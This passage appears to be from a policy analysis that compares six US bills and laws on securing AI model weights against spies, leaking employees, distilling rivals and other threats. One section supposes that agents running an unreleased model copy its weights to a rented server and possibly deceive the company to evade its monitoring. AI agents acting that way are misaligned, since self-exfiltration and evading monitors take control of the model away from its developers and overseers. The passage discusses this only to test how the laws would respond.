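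A company has its own reasons to prevent theft, but they may not be strong enough. After a spy copies the weights, the company still has its model and its customers. Much of the harm falls on other people, such as the victims of an attack planned with the model. A fine is supposed to make the company take that harm into account, but $60 million seems far too low for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

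A higher flat fine would not solve this. In RAND's example of an enforced regime, the fine started at $10 million and grew by $5 million a day. After 60 days it would reach $310 million, or 62 percent of the smaller company's yearly revenue and less than half a percent of the larger one's. A fine of 1 percent of revenue would cost the smaller company $5 million and the larger one $650 million. Neither S. 5616 nor H.R. 9925 sets fines as a share of revenue.

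The total under H.R. 9925 could exceed $60 million, because the bill does not define what counts as one violation. If leaving the server open violated three separate commitments in the plan, the Attorney General could seek $180 million. But the Attorney General "may" sue and is not required to, while the fine under S. 5616 is mandatory.

H.R. 9925 also gives a developer a reason to hide the theft. A developer that reports it on time gives the government the evidence for a $60 million penalty. If the developer hides the theft and the government finds out 300 days after the deadline, it could owe another $300 million, for a total of $360 million. Assuming the government always seeks the maximum, hiding the theft has a lower expected cost whenever the chance of discovery is below one in six. The chance may well be lower than that, since RAND found that most state operations never become public.

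A developer that doesn't report an incident risks having an employee report it. Section 4(g)(1) lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially, which should include an engineer who has seen the logs. But without the whistleblower protections in the June draft, the engineer would be taking a risk. Congress could restore those protections and reduce the penalty for developers that report promptly.

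### If an employee publishes the weights

Suppose instead that an employee with no foreign backing uses the same password and posts the file online. This theft falls outside both NSA texts because the employee is neither a state nor "highly resourced", but every hostile government can then download the model. H.R. 3919 may cover those downloads, because section 2(g)(4) defines theft as unauthorized acquisition "through any means" and the company never authorized the downloads.

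The company's duties under S. 5616 stay the same, but the leak removes the doubt about whether the bill covers the model, because a model anyone can download is plainly "accessible to users in the United States". The leak comes too late to create a duty for the previous 60 days. The company would probably not be guilty of an illegal release, since section 3(6) defines deployment as something the developer does, and the employee acted without permission.

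Under H.R. 9925, the leak is still a reportable incident, because the employee may have had permission to use the weights but not to take them. The company would have trouble hiding the leak, and anyone who found the file could report it. Section 4(a)(2)(G) concerns only "nonpublic" weights, so the company could argue that its duty to secure these weights ended when the employee published them, though it would still owe the penalty for the 60 days before.

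The outcomes under Section 1513 and the American AI Security Act are the same as before. The employee could be liable under trade secret and computer crime laws rather than under the six texts, which regulate agencies and developers.

### If a rival distills the model

Suppose instead that the company has released the model and a well-funded foreign rival distills it through thousands of customer accounts. The Office of Congressman Whitesides says such campaigns use millions of queries. At RAND's estimate of under half a cent per 1,000 tokens, five million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost less than $25,000 to generate, not counting the cost of training the new model.

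H.R. 3919 fits this case best because its definition of theft mentions public interfaces, and a rich company counts as a highly resourced actor even without government support. However, the bill would produce only advice. Section 6601 would exclude a rival that was not working for a state.

S. 5616 now clearly covers the model, because customers in the United States can use it. But section 7(a) protects "model weights and other sensitive information", and answers that the company sells to anyone are hardly sensitive. CISA could try to include limits on bulk queries, but a court might strike them down.

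Under H.R. 9925, the answer changes from yes to no because nobody has accessed the weights. Section 8(d)(3)(B) extends an emergency order to later models trained on the original model's outputs, but the order would not bind an independent rival.

Defense contract terms under section 1513 could limit queries, but the rival is using the public service, which the department may not be able to regulate through its contract. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have reviewed the model before its release, so the government would at least know which dangerous abilities the rival might copy. Gottheimer's other bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese-developed open-weight models off government devices, according to MeriTalk, so a Chinese distiller that released its copy as an open-weight model would lose the US government as a customer.

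### If the model's own agents copy the weights

In the last case, agents running on the unreleased model find the old password during a coding task and copy the weights to a rented server, without any outside thief.

H.R. 9925 applies more strongly here because the copying is an incident under section 2(7)(A) and probably also a "loss of control" under section 2(7)(C). If the agents deceived the company to get around its monitoring, section 2(7)(D) may apply as well. The company still has 72 hours to report.

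The bill's emergency power also becomes more useful, because an order against the developer can now reach the agents. The secretary of commerce could order the company to stop running the model if the danger met the test of "imminent catastrophic risk". But that would not shut down the copy on the rented server. If the company were large enough to have an IVO, an IVO that found such a risk would have to refer the case to the secretary within 72 hours, under section 5(p)(1)(B).

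CNA reports that Anthropic has pitched a rival bill to members of Congress under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model. That protects developers better against a mistaken order, but it could delay the suspension while agents are still copying files.

The result under S. 5616 is the same as in the main case, because section 7 does not depend on who the thief is. The standards might not help, though, because a rule written to stop spies might not limit what the company's own software can open. The contract terms under section 1513 could also cover AI agents, since the framework is meant to reduce risks to the department from any source.

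Section 6601 does not cover the agents because they are not a nation-state. Under H.R. 3919, the government could argue that thousands of agents with the use of a data center are "highly resourced actors", but Congress was almost certainly thinking of people and organizations. The American AI Security Act would have the NSA test models for dangerous hacking skills only before release, and these agents acted before the company had submitted the model for testing. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer has named accountability for rogue AI agents as a possible subject for the next Congress.

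### The six texts side by side

The entries for the American AI Security Act follow press accounts of the bill.

| | S. 5616 | H.R. 3919 | Section 6601 | Section 1513 | H.R. 9925 | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Any | States and other highly resourced actors | Nation-state adversaries | Any that puts the Defense Department at risk | Any | None described |
| Protected assets | Weights and other sensitive information | Models, weights, architectures, core insights | AI technologies, undefined | AI supplied to the department, including weights | Nonpublic weights | None described |
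| Duty before theft | Implement CISA's standards | None | None | Meet contract terms, once written | Large developers: publish and follow a security plan | Give the NSA access before release |
| Checking | Optional verification by Commerce | None | None | Contractor certification | Yearly auditor; also an IVO for the largest | NSA review of up to 60 days |
| Reporting a theft | None | None | None | Depends on the contract | To Commerce within 72 hours | None described |
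| Penalty | Up to $1 million a day | None | None | Loss of the contract; fraud suit for false claims | Up to $1 million per violation per day | No fine described; release generally waits for NSA's recommendations |
| Status | Died January 3, 2025 | Not passed; lapses January 3, 2027 | Law since December 18, 2025 | Law since December 18, 2025 | Not passed; Trahan is rewriting it | Referred to two House committees |
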